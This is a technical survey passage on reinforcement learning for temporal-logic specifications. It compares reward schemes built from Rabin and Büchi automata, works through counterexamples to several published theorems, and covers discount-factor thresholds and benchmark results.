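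In Jiang and colleagues' work, the temporal formula is advice about a task that already has a reward. For example, a cleaning robot earns rewards for finding rubbish, and its owner believes that rubbish tends to appear near people, so the advice is "always keep the human visible". The method finds every state-action pair from which the robot can be certain never to violate the formula, and gives these pairs a higher potential than all others. This requires knowing which transitions are possible. Where Jiang and colleagues lacked a full model, they approximated, for instance by predicting a cart's next position from its speed.

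They compared shaping with plain average-reward learning and with shielding, which forbids every action that might violate the formula. When the advice was right, shielding performed best. In one variant of the cleaning task, rubbish also appeared regularly in a corridor, and the best policy was to stay there when the human left. The shielded robot had to follow the human, so it never learned this. The advice helped the shaped robot do better than the unshaped one at first, and the robot still learned to ignore the advice where it was wrong. The same pattern appeared on a cart-pole task when they gave the learner a permitted range of $[-2,2]$ instead of the true $[-2.4,2.4]$. Shaping therefore suits advice that may be wrong, but it is not enough for a requirement that must never be violated.

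### A scheme for arbitrary advice that failed

Much advice does not come as a potential. "Move right or down" is a natural hint on a grid, but written as a bonus of 1 for those moves it has the same defect as the bonus for the cyclist. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such bonus $R^{\text{expert}}$ into a potential. The learner maintains a second table $\Phi(s,a)$, which it trains on the negated bonus while it learns the task, and it receives the shaping reward

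$$F_{t+1} = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s',a')-\Phi_t(s,a).$$

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that initializing $\Phi$ to zero leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Five years later Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this is false. In the later proof, the telescoping sum leaves $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, the current potential of the action the learner is considering, where the original proof had used the initial potential $\Phi_0$. Setting $\Phi_0$ to zero therefore removes the bias only at the first step.

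The failure is also visible without the proof. Once the second table has converged, it satisfies $\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\text{expert}}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]$. Rearranging shows that the expected shaping reward is exactly $R^{\text{expert}}$, the raw bonus. An arbitrary bonus can change the optimal policy, so the scheme is not policy-invariant.

The experiments in the 2015 paper had used only good advice, so they did not expose the error. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid and an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. An ordinary learner found the shortest path within a few episodes, but the learner with the 2015 scheme never settled on it, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back before choosing an action restored the guarantee, but on the same grid, good advice now made learning slower than no advice.

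Behboudian and colleagues' own replacement leaves the rewards unchanged. The learner adds the advice to its action values only when choosing an action, with a weight that falls to zero during training. It learned faster when the advice was good and still found the right policy when the advice was bad. But the method modifies the learner, and how fast it learns depends on how quickly the weight falls. On the small grid, they chose a decay over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, which requires knowing in advance which adviser one has.

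## Rewarding the automaton's accepting steps directly, and why it fails

Shaping needs a reward that already expresses the task. The automaton marks the steps that must recur, so one candidate is a reward that a wrapper gives the learner for each of those steps. Researchers tried this first with Rabin automata and then with limit-deterministic Büchi automata. Both times they published a theorem that maximising the reward satisfies the specification, but both theorems are false as first stated.

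### One reward function per Rabin pair

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and form the product with the environment. Each Rabin pair consists of a set $G_i$ of good states, which must keep recurring, and a set $B_i$ of bad states, which must not. Every pair has its own reward function:

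$$W_i(s,q)=\begin{cases} w_G>0 & \text{if } (s,q) \text{ is in } G_i,\\ w_B<0 & \text{if } (s,q) \text{ is in } B_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Nobody knows in advance which pair a good policy will satisfy, so the learner solves the problem once for each pair. A graph algorithm then checks where the runs of each learned policy settle.

The theorem covers specifications that some policy satisfies with probability 1. For these, Sadigh and colleagues claim that there are a pair $i^*$, a discount factor $\gamma^*<1$ and a penalty $w_B^*<0$ such that, whenever $\gamma\ge\gamma^*$ and $w_B\le w_B^*$, any algorithm that maximises the discounted sum of $W_{i^*}$ finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1. A discount factor near 1 is meant to make it worthwhile to keep returning to $G_i$, and a large penalty is meant to deter the policy from repeatedly returning to $B_i$.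 They conjectured that suitable rewards would also maximise the satisfaction probability when the highest achievable probability is below 1.

The two thresholds can't be independent, though. Suppose a robot can either wait forever in a neutral cell or cross one bad cell to reach a good cell where it can stay forever. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $w_G=1$, the good cell is worth at most 100. If the penalty is 100 or more, the robot does better to wait, even though the specification allows it to cross. A larger penalty therefore requires a discount factor closer to 1.

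### A grid that needs both pairs

Hahn and colleagues found a more serious problem, which remains even if one tunes the two numbers together. Their counterexample is a grid of four cells. The robot starts in the top left cell. The cell to the right has the label $g_0$, the cell below has the label $g_1$, and the cell diagonally opposite has the label $b$, for bad. The action *rest* keeps the robot where it is. The action *go* takes it to the other cell in its row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in its column with probability $1-p$. The specification is

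$$(\mathsf{FG}\,g_0 \vee \mathsf{FG}\,g_1)\wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg b,$$

so the robot must eventually stay in one of the two labelled goals, and either will do. It can succeed with probability 1 by choosing *go* once and then resting wherever it lands.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for each goal. Under the reward function for $g_0$, resting in the $g_0$ cell earns the positive reward forever. But if the robot lands on $g_1$, resting there brings the penalty forever, because the run keeps reading labels without $g_0$. The learner therefore does better to choose *go* again. With probability $1-p$ this takes the robot back to the start for another try, and with probability $p$ it takes the robot into the bad cell. If $x$ is the probability of reaching $g_0$ from the start in this way, then

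$$x = p + (1-p)^2 x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The same calculation for the other pair gives $1/(1+p)$. At $p=\tfrac12$ both are 2/3, so under either reward function the optimal policy fails a third of the time on a task that a trivial policy always completes. A larger penalty only gives the robot more reason to leave the wrong goal.

The claim fails because $i^*$ need not exist. A policy satisfies the formula if every run satisfies some pair, and different runs may satisfy different pairs. Sadigh and colleagues' proof relies on a proposition, which they state without proof, that a single pair works for every set of states where the runs settle. Their experiments could not have exposed the mistake, because both automata had only one pair. In one experiment, a robot on a five-by-five grid learned to visit two regions forever while avoiding a third, with rewards of ±500 and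 $\gamma=0.98$. In the other, which had 11,840 product states, the learner controlled traffic lights at two intersections, and the learned controller often met the specification. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) removes the need to choose a pair in advance by storing the pair's index in the state.

This reward can also fail with a single Rabin pair. In Hahn and colleagues' second example, the robot must visit green cells forever and never enter a blue one. One action guarantees success, while the other leads with probability $p$ to a green cell where the robot can stay, and otherwise to failure. The automaton is an ordinary deterministic Büchi automaton, which amounts to one Rabin pair with an empty set $B$, so the reward includes no penalties. For $p>\tfrac12$, the risky action has the higher average reward. It also has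 the higher discounted reward when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, so raising the discount factor doesn't help.

The proof breaks at a different step here. It relies on the satisfying policy earning more reward from a state where the supposedly optimal policy is stuck without any. But if that state is a dead end, no policy can earn reward from it. The satisfying policy is better because it never enters that state, and the proof doesn't account for this.

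### A fixed reward at accepting states

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a pair by using a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. They give a fixed reward $r_p>0$ for reaching an accepting state and 0 otherwise, with one ordinary discount factor.

Their automata can have several accepting sets $F_1,\dots,F_f$, all of which the run must visit infinitely often. For a robot that has to keep visiting both $A$ and $B$, a reward at every accepting state would let it stay at $A$ forever. The wrapper therefore keeps a list, the accepting frontier, of the sets still to visit in the current round. Only states on the list give a reward, each visit removes a set, and the list starts afresh once the robot has visited them all. (With a single accepting set, the update rule as printed in 2018 would leave the list empty after the first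 reward. A later version of the paper adds a case for this.)

Hasanbeig and colleagues state two theorems about the scheme. First, if a satisfying policy exists, the reward-optimal policy is satisfying. They call a policy satisfying if it succeeds with any probability above 0, so this theorem doesn't guarantee a high probability of success. Second, the reward-optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfaction. They reason that satisfaction is the only source of reward, so maximising reward must also maximise that probability.

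### The patrol example under a fixed reward

The patrol example refutes the second theorem. It has one accepting set, so with $r_p=1$ the learner simply gets 1 for every step that ends at a charger. The *loop* policy gets this every ten steps, and the *gamble* policy gets it at every step or, half the time, never. With $\gamma = 0.99$,

$$V(\textit{loop})=\gamma^{9}+\gamma^{19}+\cdots=\frac{\gamma^9}{1-\gamma^{10}}\approx 9.6, \qquad V(\textit{gamble})=\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=50.$$

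A learner that solves this problem perfectly will choose the gamble and fail half the time, although a policy that never fails is available.

No other setting helps. Changing $r_p$ multiplies both values by the same factor. For the discount factor, dividing one value by the other gives

$$\frac{V(\textit{gamble})}{V(\textit{loop})}=\frac12\big(1+\gamma^{-1}+\cdots+\gamma^{-9}\big) > 5,$$

so the gamble is worth more than five times as much for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It would still win if its chance of success were only 11%. With a ring of 100 cells instead of ten, a 2% chance would be enough. The fixed reward can therefore prefer a policy that almost always fails to one that never does.

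Penalizing a Rabin automaton's bad steps would not help either. The failing robot stays in a cell without a charger and reads an empty label forever, but the robot on the ring also reads empty labels infinitely often. If those steps were bad, the automaton would reject the reliable route too.

The mistake is in extending a comparison of runs to a comparison of policies. Only a satisfying run can collect rewards forever, and with a discount factor close enough to 1 such a run is worth more than one whose rewards stop. But a successful gamble earns 100 and the loop earns 9.6, although the specification treats them as equally good. The specification requires only that acceptance continue forever, while the reward depends on how often it occurs. Frequent rewards in the half of the runs where the gamble succeeds can therefore outweigh failure in the other half. Hahn and colleagues remove the dependence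 on frequency by turning the endless task into one of reaching a single goal state, and Bozkurt and colleagues do it with two discount factors. Hahn and colleagues still include a scheme with this flaw in *Mungojerrie*, with a warning that it may produce suboptimal strategies.

### Why the first experiments looked good

Most of the 2018 experiments used tasks in which the robot has to reach a target and stay there. Once it does, every step is accepting, so successful runs differ only in their arrival time $T$. If we count $\gamma^T$ as 0 for runs that never arrive, a policy's value is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, which approaches the probability of ever arriving as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The fixed reward therefore works on these tasks if the discount factor is high enough.

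In a small version of Pac-Man with two pieces of food and randomly moving ghosts, the learner found a stable winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes at $\gamma=0.9$. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning, but without the automaton, did not find one. On Sadigh and colleagues' five-by-five grid, the new method produced the same trajectories as theirs after 50 iterations instead of 600. Its automaton had three states instead of six, which halved the product to 75 states, but the learning algorithm was also different, so the speed-up isn't all due to the automaton.

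Hasanbeig and colleagues also computed a satisfaction probability during learning, and it matched the result of PRISM, a standard model checker. This number would not have revealed the flaw, because it is the highest probability any policy can achieve, not the learned policy's own probability. In the patrol example, it would be 1 at the dock, although the learned policy succeeds half the time.

### The certified version

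Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, extended the method to continuous environments but limited the guarantee to finite ones. The journal version of the same title, by Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), assumes that the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities and trains in episodes that restart from the initial state. Its main theorem states that, for some discount factor "close enough to 1", an optimal policy for the product also maximises the satisfaction probability. The theorem no longer mentions finite state spaces, but its proof divides the product into transient states and finitely many recurrent classes (sets of states that a run never leaves once it enters). This division is always possible for a finite product but may not be for a continuous one.

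With a constant discount factor, the theorem would still be false, as the patrol example shows. But the proof uses what the paper calls "a possible tuning strategy", in which the discount factor is a constant $\eta<1$ after a step with a positive reward and 1 after every other step. Waiting for a reward then doesn't reduce its value. In the patrol example with $\eta=0.99$, the loop is worth $1+\eta+\eta^2+\cdots=100$ and the gamble 50, so the learner correctly chooses the loop. Anyone who reads only the theorem and the reward function, and runs Q-learning with an ordinary discount factor, will end up with a learner that takes the gamble.

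Under this discounting, every satisfying run has a return of $r_p/(1-\eta)$, however rare its rewards are. A run that collects $k$ rewards and then fails has a return of $r_p(1-\eta^k)/(1-\eta)$. At $\eta=0.99$, a robot that charges 69 times before it gets stuck therefore earns about half as much as one that charges forever. So $\eta$ must be close to 1, and how close depends on how many rewards failing runs can collect, which depends on the unknown environment.

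By the same formulas, the optimal value multiplied by $(1-\eta)/r_p$ estimates the maximum satisfaction probability. The estimate is exact only in the limit, because rewards from failing runs raise it at any fixed $\eta$. In the 2023 experiments, with $\eta$ at 0.95 or 0.99 on the finite problems, the learned estimate was within 0.06 of the true maximum on 18 of the 20 benchmarks that PRISM could solve. On two versions of a slippery frozen lake task, the estimates were 0.85 and 0.74 instead of 0.97.

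The journal version also uses neural networks for problems such as the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent learned to fetch a key and unlock a door. Hasanbeig and colleagues do not measure how far the policies learned this way are from optimal.

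## Turning an endless task into reaching one goal state

The fixed reward fails because a run that accepts often earns more than one that accepts rarely. In 2018 Hahn and colleagues removed this difference by giving each run at most one reward. They add a goal state $t$ to the product MDP and choose a number $\zeta$ (zeta) between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it jumps to $t$ with probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise continues. The learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching $t$ and no other reward, so its expected reward is the probability of reaching $t$.

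This takes very little extra software. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) describes a wrapper that acts at every accepting transition. With probability $1-\zeta$, it gives the reward and ends the episode. It doesn't need the transition probabilities and doesn't change the learner's update rule.

A run that takes $n$ accepting transitions avoids the goal with probability $\zeta^n$. If it takes infinitely many, it reaches the goal with probability 1, however far apart the transitions are. In the patrol example, *loop* therefore scores 1. With *gamble*, half of the runs reach the goal and the other half never take an accepting transition, so the score is ½. These scores are exactly the satisfaction probabilities, whatever $\zeta$ is, and they would be the same for a ring of a thousand cells.

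### Certain success and best success

The match is exact here only because the failing runs never charge. In general, let $N$ be the number of accepting transitions that a run under policy $\pi$ would take if no goal state interrupted it. The probability of reaching the goal is then

$$p_\pi(\zeta)=\Pr(N=\infty)+\sum_{n<\infty}\Pr(N=n)\,(1-\zeta^n).$$

The first term is the probability that the automaton accepts. The sum is the probability wrongly added by runs that accept a few times and then stop, so $p_\pi(\zeta)$ can overestimate a policy's probability of acceptance but never underestimate it.

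The theorem has two parts. The first is that, for every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, a policy reaches the goal with probability 1 if and only if the automaton accepts with probability 1. This follows from the formula, because a failing run has a finite $N$ and so misses the goal with positive probability $\zeta^N$. So if some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, maximizing the probability of reaching the goal yields such a policy, even with $\zeta=0.5$.

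When no policy is certain to succeed, the undeserved credit can change the ranking of policies. The second part of the theorem gives a threshold $\zeta'<1$ such that, for every $\zeta>\zeta'$, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal also maximises the probability of acceptance. Because $1-\zeta^n\le n(1-\zeta)$, the undeserved credit of a policy is at most $(1-\zeta)f_\pi$, where $f_\pi$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a set of states that it never leaves. In a finite MDP, $f_\pi$ is finite for every positional policy. Let $f_{\max}$ be its largest value over the finitely many positional policies that don't randomise, and let $\delta$ be the gap in acceptance probability between the best of these policies and the best of the rest. If $(1-\zeta)f_{\max}<\delta$, no inferior policy has enough undeserved credit to rank above an optimal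 one.

### Why the threshold depends on the environment

Suppose one policy takes exactly 100 accepting transitions and then stops forever, while another succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise never accepts. The specification gives the first policy a value of 0. But at $\zeta=0.99$, the first policy reaches the goal with probability $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$ and ranks above the second. At $\zeta=0.999$, that probability falls to about 0.10. The ranking changes at $\zeta\approx 0.991$, while the proof's more conservative condition requires $\zeta$ to be above 0.994.

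No one can work out this threshold without knowing the transition probabilities. To see this, replace the first policy with one that uses a fragile charger, which breaks for good with probability $q$ after each visit. Its satisfaction probability is 0 for every $q>0$, but it reaches the goal with probability

$$\frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta+\zeta q}.$$

At $\zeta=0.99$ this is 0.50 if $q=0.01$ and 0.91 if $q=0.001$. To rank it below the policy that succeeds with probability 0.6, one needs $\zeta>1/(1+1.5q)$, which approaches 1 as $q$ approaches 0. The states, actions and labels are the same in all these environments, so an engineer who has to choose $\zeta$ beforehand can't tell which value is high enough. (Whether a different translation could avoid such a threshold is a separate question.)

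Even where the first part of the theorem applies, a low $\zeta$ can make learning hard. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a model with 41 states and one real decision. One action leads through a chain full of accepting transitions to failure, and the other leads through a chain without any to success. After 20 accepting transitions at $\zeta=0.5$, a failing run has reached the goal with probability 0.999999, which a learner can hardly distinguish from 1. Q-learning ran for 20,000 episodes at each value of $\zeta$. At low values it assigned both actions the same value and mixed them, so it succeeded half the time. As $\zeta$ approached 1, the success rate jumped to 1.

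### Guesses that do not need the future

So far the theorem compares policies by the probability that the automaton accepts. This comparison carries over to the specification itself only if the automaton is good for MDPs, meaning that its guesses don't lower the best achievable probability. Having to guess the next coin toss does lower it, but having to guess where a run has already settled doesn't, because the learner can wait until the run has settled in an end component before making the guess.

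This also repairs the earlier attempt with Rabin automata, which failed on the four-cell grid because the learner had to choose one Rabin pair before the run began. In their 2022 paper, Hahn and colleagues turn a Rabin automaton with $k$ pairs into a Büchi automaton with $k+1$ copies of its states. The run starts in copy 0, which has no accepting transitions, and the learner may jump once to copy $i$. In that copy, the good states of pair $i$ count as accepting, and visiting a bad state of that pair rejects the run. On the grid, the robot can choose *go*, see which of the two goals it has reached, jump to the copy for that goal and rest, so it succeeds with probability 1.

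In their 2019 paper on these automata, Hahn and colleagues test whether other automata are good for MDPs with a two-player game. The game uses two automata for the same language, one of them already known to be good for MDPs. In each round, the first player picks a letter and a transition in the known automaton, and the second picks a transition for the same letter in the other one. If the second player has a strategy that produces an accepting run whenever the first player does, the other automaton is also good for MDPs, because the strategy only uses letters that have already appeared. Hahn and colleagues applied the test to automata that a standard tool had produced from 1,000 random LTL formulas. Of these, 315 were deterministic and needed no test. Using the game, in some cases with extra information for the second player, they showed that another 115 were good for MDPs. The test was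 inconclusive for 501 and ran out of time on the remaining 69.

A larger automaton can be better for learning than a smaller one. Hahn and colleagues constructed "slim" automata, which offer at most two transitions for each letter. In one task, Q-learning found an optimal policy with a slim automaton of 275 states but not, under the same settings, with the usual limit-deterministic automaton of 7 states. Early in training, the learner resolves the automaton's choices at random, and with many options it rarely finds a combination that leads to a reward. In another task, the slim automaton allowed the jump only after two promising observations in a row, which prevented the learner from committing too early.

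### Paying at every accepting transition

A reward given only at the goal arrives late. At $\zeta=0.99$, a satisfying run takes 100 accepting transitions on average before it is rewarded, which is a thousand steps on the ring of the patrol example. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) keeps the random ending but gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, including the one that ends the run. The learner then maximises the undiscounted total reward.

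This doesn't change the ranking of policies. Let $M$ be the number of accepting transitions that a run takes before it ends, which is also its total reward. Each of them leads to the goal with the same probability $1-\zeta$, so the expected number of visits to the goal is $(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}[M]$. A run can visit the goal at most once, so this expected number is also the probability of reaching it:

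$$p_\pi(\zeta)=(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}[M].$$

Every policy's score is thus multiplied by the same constant, $1/(1-\zeta)$, and both parts of the theorem carry over. (In words, the published theorem divides by $1-\zeta$ where it should multiply, but its formula is correct.)

The random ending can also be replaced by discounting. To take more than $n$ accepting transitions, a run must survive the first $n$ coin tosses, so $\Pr(M>n)=\zeta^n\Pr(N>n)$, where $N$ is again the number without interruption. Summing over $n$ gives

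$$\mathbb{E}[M]=\sum_{n\ge 0}\Pr(M>n)=\sum_{n\ge 0}\zeta^n\Pr(N>n)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\zeta^i\Big].$$

The right-hand side describes a run that never jumps to a goal. The learner earns 1 for the first accepting transition, $\zeta$ for the second, $\zeta^2$ for the third and so on. The discount applies only when the learner has earned a reward, as in the proof of Hasanbeig and colleagues' certified version. Adding an ordinary discount gives Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors.

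The two versions have the same expected totals, but the totals vary more with random endings. At $\zeta=0.99$, every satisfying run earns exactly 100 with discounting. With random endings, it earns 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 99.5, and this noise makes learning harder. However, random endings work with any learning algorithm, whereas discounting requires one whose discount factor can change from step to step, so the discounted version is not strictly algorithm-independent.

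### Running Q-learning on the translated problem

The theorems concern undiscounted rewards, but Q-learning is only guaranteed to converge with a discount factor below 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues show what can go wrong without discounting in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, the longer 2020 paper on the revision. In their example, the learner can wait, which changes nothing, or take a risky action, an accepting transition that may lead to a dead end. A few lucky attempts can push the estimate for the risky action close to 1, although its true value is 2/3 at $\zeta=0.5$. Waiting leads back to the same state, so each update for waiting moves its estimate towards the highest estimate for that state. The estimate for waiting can therefore rise to the same inflated value, and it can never fall again. With a reward at every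 accepting transition, the estimates can grow without limit.

Even correct values may not identify a good policy. If one action eventually reaches the goal and another postpones the decision, both have value 1, but a learner that always postpones never reaches it. In their 2018 experiments, Hahn and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value.

An ordinary discount factor $\gamma<1$ solves both problems, but it brings back the preference for frequent acceptance if it is too low. With the reward at the goal and $\zeta=0.99$, the patrol example gives these values:

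| Discount factor $\gamma$ | *loop* | *gamble* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

At $\gamma=0.99$ the learner still takes the risk, because discounting reduces a reward a thousand steps away to almost nothing. Raising $\zeta$ alone would make this worse by delaying the reward further.

A high enough $\gamma$ always exists, because these problems have Blackwell-optimal policies, which are optimal for every discount factor above some level and also for the undiscounted total. Hahn and colleagues cite a bound on that level for an MDP with $n$ states whose transition probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators up to $M$:

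$$1-\big((n!)^2\,2^{2n+3}M^{2n^2}\big)^{-1}.$$

The patrol example with its goal state has $n=14$ and $M=200$, and for these values the decimal expansion of the bound begins with more than 900 nines. The table shows that a discount factor of 0.999 is enough, so the bound proves that a suitable discount factor exists but doesn't help in choosing one.

### Benchmarks

In 2018 Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning on 21 small models, including both counterexamples to the Rabin rewards. The models had 3 to 122 environment states, and their automata had up to 25 states. The learned probabilities agreed with a model checker's on all 21. But in 19 of them the best achievable probability was 1, so any $\zeta$ would have been correct in theory, and the results are thin evidence about the threshold. The other two were a slippery frozen lake, where the best probability was 0.823, and a model where it was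 0.5.

The 2020 comparison tested four rewards on 11 models, whose products had 8 to 462 states. The rewards were the original one at the goal, 1 per accepting transition with a random ending, the version that discounts only at rewards, and the flawed fixed reward. Hahn and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each, with $\gamma=0.99999$ throughout, in 207,900 runs that took more than 100 days of processor time. The table shows six of the models. Each entry is the shortest training time, in seconds, among settings whose learned value was within 5% of the estimated maximum and whose policies were within 1% of the best satisfaction probability.

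| Task | Product states | Reward at goal | Random ending | Discount at rewards | Fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or risky route | 8 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Small frozen lake | 48 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 0.38 | 8.74 |
| Five-by-five grid | 75 | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| Large frozen lake | 192 | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| Grid with random wind | 260 | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
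| Traffic lights | 462 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.11 |

The random-ending version gives rewards earlier, but this did not help. Q-learning overestimated its values by a factor of up to about 3.5, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to the noisy reward totals and the very high discount factor. They suggest that double Q-learning, whose estimator has the opposite bias, might fix this, and they leave open whether other algorithms would have the same problem.

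The first row of the table shows that a run can learn the right policy by accident, even when the reward is wrong. The safe route accepts at every other step with certainty, and the risky one accepts at every step with probability 0.9. Under the fixed reward, the risky route is worth almost twice as much, but the selected run took the safe one because Q-learning had not converged.

A user without a model checker has only the learned values to go by, which can be misleading. Hahn and colleagues tested this by selecting the fastest setting by learned value alone. With the reward at the goal, its policies missed the 1% mark on 6 of the 11 models, compared with 7 for the random ending and only 2 for discounting at rewards.

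All these experiments restart the environment regularly. In a comparison from March 2026, Kazemi and colleagues tested the 2018 reduction without restarts on ten models with 4 to 2,592 environment states. For each model, they tried 200 random combinations of settings, training for 10 million steps with each. On many models, no combination produced a policy that ever satisfied the specification. Without restarts, a learner that enters a part of the product with no way back cannot explore the rest. With restarts and hand-tuned settings, the reduction found optimal policies on all ten models. It was faster than Kazemi and colleagues' own average-reward method on five models and slower on four.

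### Continuous time, fairness and several objectives

*Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2023) extends the reduction to environments where the time between steps is random. The reduction now multiplies the rate of every transition out of an accepting state by $\zeta$ and sends the remaining rate to the goal. The theorem still holds, with its threshold. On ten models with up to 24,672 product states, Q-learning with $\zeta=0.99$ estimated the satisfaction probability correctly each time. The best achievable probability was again 1 or very close to it in all ten.

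They also consider a second objective, the long-run share of time spent in accepting states. They argue that a single Mars rover should take the route that is certain to work, but that losing a few drones from a fleet may be acceptable if the others spend more time where they are useful. For the fleet, a reward for time in accepting states is correct, and the risky route is the best choice.

A specification may combine $k$ fairness requirements, such as "if requests keep coming, grants must keep coming". A deterministic automaton for such a combination, called a Streett automaton, can grow exponentially in $k$ when translated into an ordinary Büchi automaton. In 2022 Hahn and colleagues avoided this growth by adding an opponent during training. Once the learner claims that its run has settled, the opponent may challenge it on any of the $k$ requirements, and the learner must then meet that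 requirement. The resulting automaton needs only $k+2$ copies of the original states. However, the final policy needs more memory, because it must track the order in which the run last met the requirements, and there are up to $k!$ such orders.

When there are several specifications, a single satisfaction probability no longer defines the best policy. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* translates the specifications into one reward, either by weighting them or by ranking them in strict order of priority.

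## Using two discount factors

The goal-state reduction needs two numbers in practice: $\zeta$ for the random jump, and an ordinary discount factor so that Q-learning converges. Bozkurt and colleagues drop the goal state and the jump, and put both numbers into the discounting. Their learner stays in the ordinary product MDP, where every state $s$ has a reward and a discount factor of its own:

$$R(s)=\begin{cases}1-\gamma_B & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \Gamma(s)=\begin{cases}\gamma_B & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting},\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

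with $0<\gamma_B<\gamma<1$. The return of a run $s_0s_1s_2\ldots$ is

$$G=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}R(s_i)\prod_{j=0}^{i-1}\Gamma(s_j).$$

In their experiments, $\gamma_B$ is 0.99 and $\gamma$ is 0.99999. A future reward therefore loses 1% of its value for every accepting state before it, but only 0.001% for every other state. A run that visits an accepting state at every step earns $(1-\gamma_B)(1+\gamma_B+\gamma_B^2+\cdots)=1$, the most any run can earn, so one can compare returns directly with probabilities.

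The patrol example has accepting transitions instead of accepting states, but the calculation is the same. Each lap of the ring consists of nine ordinary steps and one accepting step, so the value $V$ of *loop* satisfies $V=\gamma^9(1-\gamma_B+\gamma_BV)$, which gives

$$V(\textit{loop})=\frac{\gamma^9(1-\gamma_B)}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^9},\qquad V(\textit{gamble})=\frac12.$$

| $\gamma_B$ | $\gamma$ | *loop* | *gamble* |
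|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

When the two discount factors are equal, as in the first and last rows, the scheme is just the flawed fixed reward multiplied by a constant, and the learner takes the gamble. *Loop* beats the gamble only if $\gamma^9$ exceeds $1/(2-\gamma_B)$, so roughly, $9(1-\gamma)$ must be smaller than $1-\gamma_B$. The nine ordinary steps of a lap must together discount the return less than the one accepting step does. On a ring of 1,000 cells, even the settings in the third row fail narrowly, with *loop* worth 0.499.

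### Why the values approach probabilities

The general condition has the same form. Bozkurt and colleagues treat $\gamma_B$ as a function of $\gamma$ and require

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1^-}\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B(\gamma)}=0.$$

Both factors approach 1, but $\gamma$ does so much faster, for example with $1-\gamma=(1-\gamma_B)^2$. The value of every positional policy, from every state, then converges to the probability that the policy's run visits accepting states infinitely often.

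The proof fixes a policy and looks at where its runs settle. In a finite product, every run ends up in a recurrent class, where it keeps visiting every state. Take an accepting state $s$ in such a class, and let $n$ be the average number of steps the run spends elsewhere before it returns to $s$. Those steps can shrink the later return by a factor of $\gamma$ each, but no more. (This is true even of accepting states, because the reward there makes up for the stronger discount.) The average of $\gamma^N$ over a random number of steps $N$ is at least $\gamma$ to the power of the average, by Jensen's inequality. The value of $s$ therefore satisfies $v(s)\ge 1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B\gamma^n v(s)$, and solving for $v(s)$ gives

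$$v(s)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^n}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+n\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}}.$$

The fraction in the last denominator is the one from the limit condition, so $v(s)$ approaches 1.

Two things remain. A satisfying run may need some time to reach its recurrent class, say $m$ steps on average, and this costs it at most a factor of $\gamma^m$. A failing run can earn rewards only before it settles. If that takes $m'$ steps on average, its expected return is at most $1-\gamma_B^{m'}$, even if every one of those steps is accepting. Writing $p$ for the policy's satisfaction probability and $v_{\min}$ for the lowest value among accepting states in recurrent classes, one gets

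$$\gamma^m\,v_{\min}\,p\;\le\;v\;\le\;p+(1-\gamma_B^{m'})(1-p).$$

Both sides converge to $p$. A $\gamma$ that is too low undervalues runs that accept rarely, and a $\gamma_B$ that is too low overvalues runs that accept for a while and then fail.

As with $\zeta$, a best policy ranks highest whenever $\gamma$ exceeds some threshold below 1. Alur and colleagues point out that this threshold also depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

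### Why both discounts should be below 1

A fixed point of Q-learning is a table of values that its updates leave unchanged on average. If all discount factors are at most $\gamma<1$, one round of averaged updates multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most $\gamma$, so there is only one fixed point. Q-learning converges to this correct table from any starting values if it keeps trying every action and reduces its step size suitably. At $\gamma=0.99999$ this guarantee is weak, because halving the error can take about 69,000 rounds.

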